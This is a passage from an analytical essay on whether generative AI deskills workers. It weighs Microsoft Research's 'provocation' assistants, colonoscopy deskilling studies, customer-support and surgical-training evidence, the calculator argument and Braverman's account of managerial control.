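ExtendAI builds on what the user has written, so it may also build on the user's mistakes. Some participants said it mostly confirmed what they already thought, and one noticed he had been "looking for sentences confirming my strategy". Another warned that this confirmation would make him overconfident. In the April post, Microsoft Research acknowledges the risk of reinforcing existing biases.

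RecommendAI was better at introducing unfamiliar ideas, so combining the two assistants would be sensible. The analyst could write down her first thoughts about Portugal, read the AI's criticism, and only then see a few options she hadn't considered. Microsoft recommends alternating between new ideas and support for the user's own reasoning. But Reicherts and colleagues tested the assistants separately, so their results don't show whether a combination would keep the advantages of both. People might still ignore whatever they disagreed with, as they did with both assistants.

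### Skill that outlasts the session

Fifteen interviews can reveal that junior staff fear embarrassment, which a designer needs to know, but 15 or 24 people can't establish how well a tool works for most workers. For anyone worried about deskilling, the short sessions are a more serious limitation than the small samples. The design studies looked at people's decisions, remarks and opinions while they used a tool or just afterwards. Only the school experiment tested anyone days later, and it tested how well pupils remembered and understood two passages, not their general reading comprehension.

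Drosos and colleagues drew on older research by Salomon that gives reason to hope provocations could have a lasting effect. Salomon used computers to ask students critical questions at intervals as they read, such as what kind of image they had formed from the text, and their reading comprehension improved lastingly. But Salomon's students had to answer questions about their own understanding, whereas a provocation about an AI suggestion often already contains the criticism.

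The analyst might therefore come to rely on the software to question her work as well as to draft it. One participant in the study of provocations said they let him think less about how to structure his data, although the researchers observed him thinking about it more. They suspect he felt less responsible for spotting what was missing. Over a year, that feeling could matter more than the extra thinking in any one session.

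*Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Glassman and colleagues, 2025), an account of the 2025 Tools for Thought workshop, lists the effects of prolonged use on critical thinking as an open question. A study could have some analysts work with provocations for a year and others with an ordinary assistant, then give them all a flawed market report with no comments attached and count the mistakes each group catches.

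## How does his view compare with other arguments about deskilling and augmentation?

Researchers have run a similar study on doctors, and the results are relevant to a difference between Rintel and his colleague Sarkar. Rintel usually writes about risks, while Sarkar, at least on stage, talks as if AI has already done some of the damage.

### Has anyone lost a skill?

In his TEDAI talk, Sarkar repeats the September 2025 post's worries about ideas, critical thinking and memory, and adds that people who work with AI find it harder to manage their own thinking. He compares the result to inventing "a cure for exercise" and says that unused brains "get worse at brain things".

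The remark about unused brains, like the muscle metaphor in the post, turns a claim about effort into one about ability. In his notes, Sarkar supports the remark mainly with Bainbridge's argument about automation and a paper on memory, rather than with tests of office workers before and after they started using AI.

The most striking evidence for the stronger claim comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The AI was not generative; it marked possible growths on the doctor's screen. After four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021, the same doctors worked with or without it depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction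 and the three months after, excluding the first 100 at each centre while doctors got used to the system.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) on days when they worked without it. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

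That is a large drop for such experienced doctors, but other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The two centres with the highest detection rates also had the biggest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

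In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, asks whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, or had changed their habits. The researchers' explanation is also closer to habit, since they suggest that doctors who are used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. Doctors can presumably correct a lapse in attention much sooner than they can relearn a lost skill.

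A Norwegian trial tested what happens after the AI is taken away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas, so the rows of the table are not comparable.

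| Share of patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (still using AI on other days) |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group ended up significantly better or worse than it began. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have suffered a temporary effect that would have faded once they stopped using AI. That would explain why the two studies differ, but so would the busier Polish clinics. The Norwegian result also has weaknesses. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between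 the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Some also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish finding as a "signal", the label for results from single studies or from designs open to confounding. This seems about right. Even a firm result would not apply directly to the analyst, whose work involves much more than spotting things on a screen.

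An experiment with logic puzzles is a little closer to her situation. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, but because they chose whether to ask, part of the gap may reflect existing differences between them and those who didn't. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find better performance with AI and flat or reduced ability without it. It cautions that this does not prove erosion at scale, because the data companies collect on AI use mostly show people using skills they already have. For now, Rintel's word "risk" fits the evidence better than Sarkar's flat statement about brains.

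### Who gains and who loses?

In *Generative AI at Work*, a large study of augmentation, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) examined the staged introduction of an AI assistant among 5,172 customer-support agents. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, also found a downside for top performers, because the AI disrupted the way they worked.

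One explanation is that the assistant spreads the habits of the best agents. A newcomer might learn in the first week how to calm an angry customer, instead of working it out over a year. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2024) also report evidence that the assistant helps workers learn, so they may keep some of the gain. These results come from thousands of people doing their real jobs, and they are evidence against the view that AI mainly harms beginners.

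Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has seen novices fare much worse. He observed robotic surgery in teaching hospitals for more than two years. On the podcast Awesome at Your Job, he explains that the robot lets a surgeon do the whole operation alone. The trainee helps set up the robot and then watches for four and a half hours, with perhaps 15 minutes of hands-on work. Beane told UC Santa Barbara's news service that trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice".

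In *Shadow Learning*, his paper on these trainees, Beane reports that only a minority became competent, partly by ignoring the approved way of learning. They specialised in robotic technique early, at the expense of their general training. They rehearsed in the abstract, though their teachers valued realistic practice, and operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. The surgeons may have shut trainees out without meaning to, because an expert who can work faster alone has less use for a slow beginner. The hospital benefits at once but discovers the gap in training only when the beginner is supposed to be ready. Beane says he has since found the same problem in more than 30 kinds of occupation.

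The novices Brynjolfsson studied already had their own customers, and the AI helped them with work they would have done anyway, whereas the novices Beane studied lost work because the machine helped the expert. Brynjolfsson also measured issues resolved per hour, which shows how productive someone is with the assistant. Beane asks whether a trainee will eventually be able to operate on patients.

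Both things could happen in the analyst's office. An assistant trained on her best reports could show her junior colleague how she sets one out, which would improve his first attempt at a report on Spain. But if the AI lets her finish the Portuguese report in a morning, she may stop asking him to collect competitors' prices for it, and he would lose the chance to learn why she distrusts some of those prices.

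How a programmer uses the assistant also matters. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, between 2018 and 2025. The study infers AI use from a pattern in their practice records. This pattern was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the teams for elite contests. The study's interpretation is that contests without AI select people who used it to practise more and screen out people who used it to avoid practising. On this reading, two programmers can submit the same AI-assisted answer and have learned very different amounts from it.

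Rintel and his colleagues write more about how a person uses a tool than about who gets the work. A provocation can make the analyst think harder about Portugal, but it doesn't give her junior any work. Beane also thinks design can help to a degree, and he wants chatbots to ask users by default whether they would like to try the task themselves or know another person who could help them learn it. But he thinks healthy learning also needs challenge, contact with the wider work around a task, and bonds of trust with other people. The analyst's employer would have to provide for that by keeping the junior on the project even when she could finish sooner without him.

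### The calculator argument

Perhaps it doesn't matter if the junior never learns to estimate the size of a market, as long as a machine can do it reliably. In a 2025 column about the survey of knowledge workers, Parmy Olson recalls that Socrates feared writing would ruin people's memories, and that people later expected calculators to destroy mathematical skill and satellite navigation to leave us unable to find our way. She concedes that we may have become lazier about arithmetic and navigation, but says people have mostly found other uses for their brains.

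The argument is stronger than it may sound, because practice takes time. Someone practising long division could spend that hour on something a machine can't do. Few people would want their accountant to add up columns by hand just to keep up the skill. On this view, losing a skill is often a sensible trade, and critics of AI are worried about losing skills that will soon be as optional as long division.

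But a calculator is a poor model for much of what AI does. It gives the correct answer to a definite question every time, so its user only needs to choose the right calculation and notice typing errors. The analyst's €90 million was a plausible answer to a slightly different question, and she caught the mistake because she knew how people make such estimates. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, interprets its results to mean that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves developers to supply the missing judgment.

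The calculator argument works well when someone without the skill can check the result. A bookkeeper who has forgotten how to add quickly can still compare a total with the bank statement. There is no similar record for checking a judgment about Portugal, and checking one takes much of the same knowledge as making it, so the argument works badly there.

Better AI would move some tasks from the second kind to the first, but Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* that it would make the larger problem worse. They consider factual errors a problem that engineers know how to fix. They worry more about work with no single right answer. A summary can be free of errors and still leave out what its reader most needed, and people tend to accept anything that looks good enough. The more work people can safely hand over, the less they practise that kind of judgment.

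This reply would be much weaker if AI became better at judgment too. Sarkar considers that possibility at the end of his talk and gives two reasons to keep protecting human thought. The first, that people may have strengths nobody has recognised yet, is a guess. The second, that thinking well is essential to human agency and flourishing, is a claim about what makes a good life. That claim would hold even if machines never made a mistake, but it won't persuade an employer who only wants the report.

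Education is different because the report is only a means to learning. For *The New Calculator?*, Simkute, Kewenig and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 students and 11 educators at two British universities between December 2023 and February 2024. Rintel is the fourth of the paper's five authors. Sixteen of the students used generative AI to summarise information and 15 to structure their work, but 12 said it could also help them engage more deeply with their studies. Both students and educators raised concerns about skill development.

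Some of the deeper engagement came from the AI's unreliability. Six students described working harder on the material because they doubted an answer or wanted to find the right one. One checked the AI's claims against the original paper, and another found that even an answer she knew was "completely wrong" gave her something to work from. With a more reliable system, they would not have needed to make that effort and might have learned less. But the students volunteered for the study, 21 of the 26 were in the humanities, and Simkute and colleagues did not test what they had learned.

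Seven of the 11 educators accepted AI as a complement to learning, within limits such as students doing the core work themselves. Schools can treat calculators similarly, by teaching children to add by hand before letting them use one. This rule is harder to apply to the analyst's junior colleague, because nobody at his company has decided which parts of a market report are core work.

### Who controls the work?

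The worker's employer would have to decide, and Harry Braverman would not have expected the decision to favour the worker. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Braverman traces deskilling to managers' control of work. Workers who know how to do a job can influence how long it takes and are expensive to replace. Managers therefore have a reason to gather that knowledge, plan the work themselves and leave others to carry out simple steps. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution.

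New machines help managers separate the planning of work from doing it, but don't force them to. One of Braverman's examples is the numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal by following a program. A machinist could have learned to write the program, but managers could instead give that job to someone in an office and pay the machinist less to load and watch the machine.

A manager could do the same to the analyst by having AI draft the reports and hiring someone cheaper to check six of them a day against a checklist. Provocations could still appear beside every paragraph, but nobody would have time to think about them. An interface can't change that, which makes Braverman's argument the most serious challenge to the remedies Rintel and his colleagues propose.

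Rintel's joint research suggests two possible replies to Braverman, though Rintel has not presented them as such. The first is that he and his colleagues take working conditions into account. In their 2025 survey, they identified lack of time and the belief that checking was outside one's job as reasons for not thinking critically. One participant in sales, whom Olson quotes, said "I must reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job". But managers set quotas and job descriptions, so this finding supports Braverman's argument at least as much as it answers it. The main remedy the researchers propose is still to improve the software.

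The other reply is that Braverman's own example allows for a tool's design to affect who does the skilled work. If managers could have let machinists write the programs, the technology didn't determine who wrote them, and a different tool might have made it easier to choose the machinists. A manager can easily replace an analyst with a lower-paid checker if the software produces finished reports. The manager has some cause to keep her if the software can't start until someone supplies a plan and reasons, but the manager also chooses which kind of software to buy.

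Rintel's role as a partner investigator in the Australian centre on the quality of work brings him closer to these questions. Jeremic (2025), in *New $94.6 million ARC Centre of Excellence to empower workers*, describes a programme led by Sharon Parker, an expert on work design at Curtin University. Its research covers partnerships between people and machines, collaboration across time and distance, and skills for the future workforce. Parker wants developers to design technology, and employers to implement it, in ways that "enhance, rather than erode, the human experience of work". According to the Australian Research Council's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Quality Work in a Digital Age*, the centre is also meant to provide guidance for government and industry. Research on how employers organise jobs could fill the gap that Braverman exposes. However, the centre is new, and Rintel's role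 in it is evidence of his interests more than of his findings.

Olson asks why Microsoft, which planned to spend $80 billion on AI in 2025, would publish a paper that seems to show its products making people think less. She suspects that the company wants to keep its tools useful, since customers may blame the AI if their employees' work gets worse. She calls this "refreshingly thoughtful". But she overstates the survey's findings, as the *Fortune* headline does, when she writes that participants reported that their skills were atrophying.

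In *The New Calculator?*, Simkute and colleagues acknowledge that those of them who work for the technology company are "directly invested" in the adoption of generative AI, and that this may influence their questions and interpretations. Beane also has a stake, because he heads a start-up building software that shows companies how AI affects their employees' skills. These commercial motives don't make the findings false, and might even encourage good research, but they could affect which remedies the researchers look for.

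Rintel could reply (this is again a reconstruction) that he has published results unfavorable to the product, such as those of the school experiment on note-taking. But most of the tools his team has built are designed for users who keep AI switched on. The analyst could adapt Bainbridge's remedy of regular manual control by writing one report in five without AI. She would need no new software, but her manager would have to give her the time.
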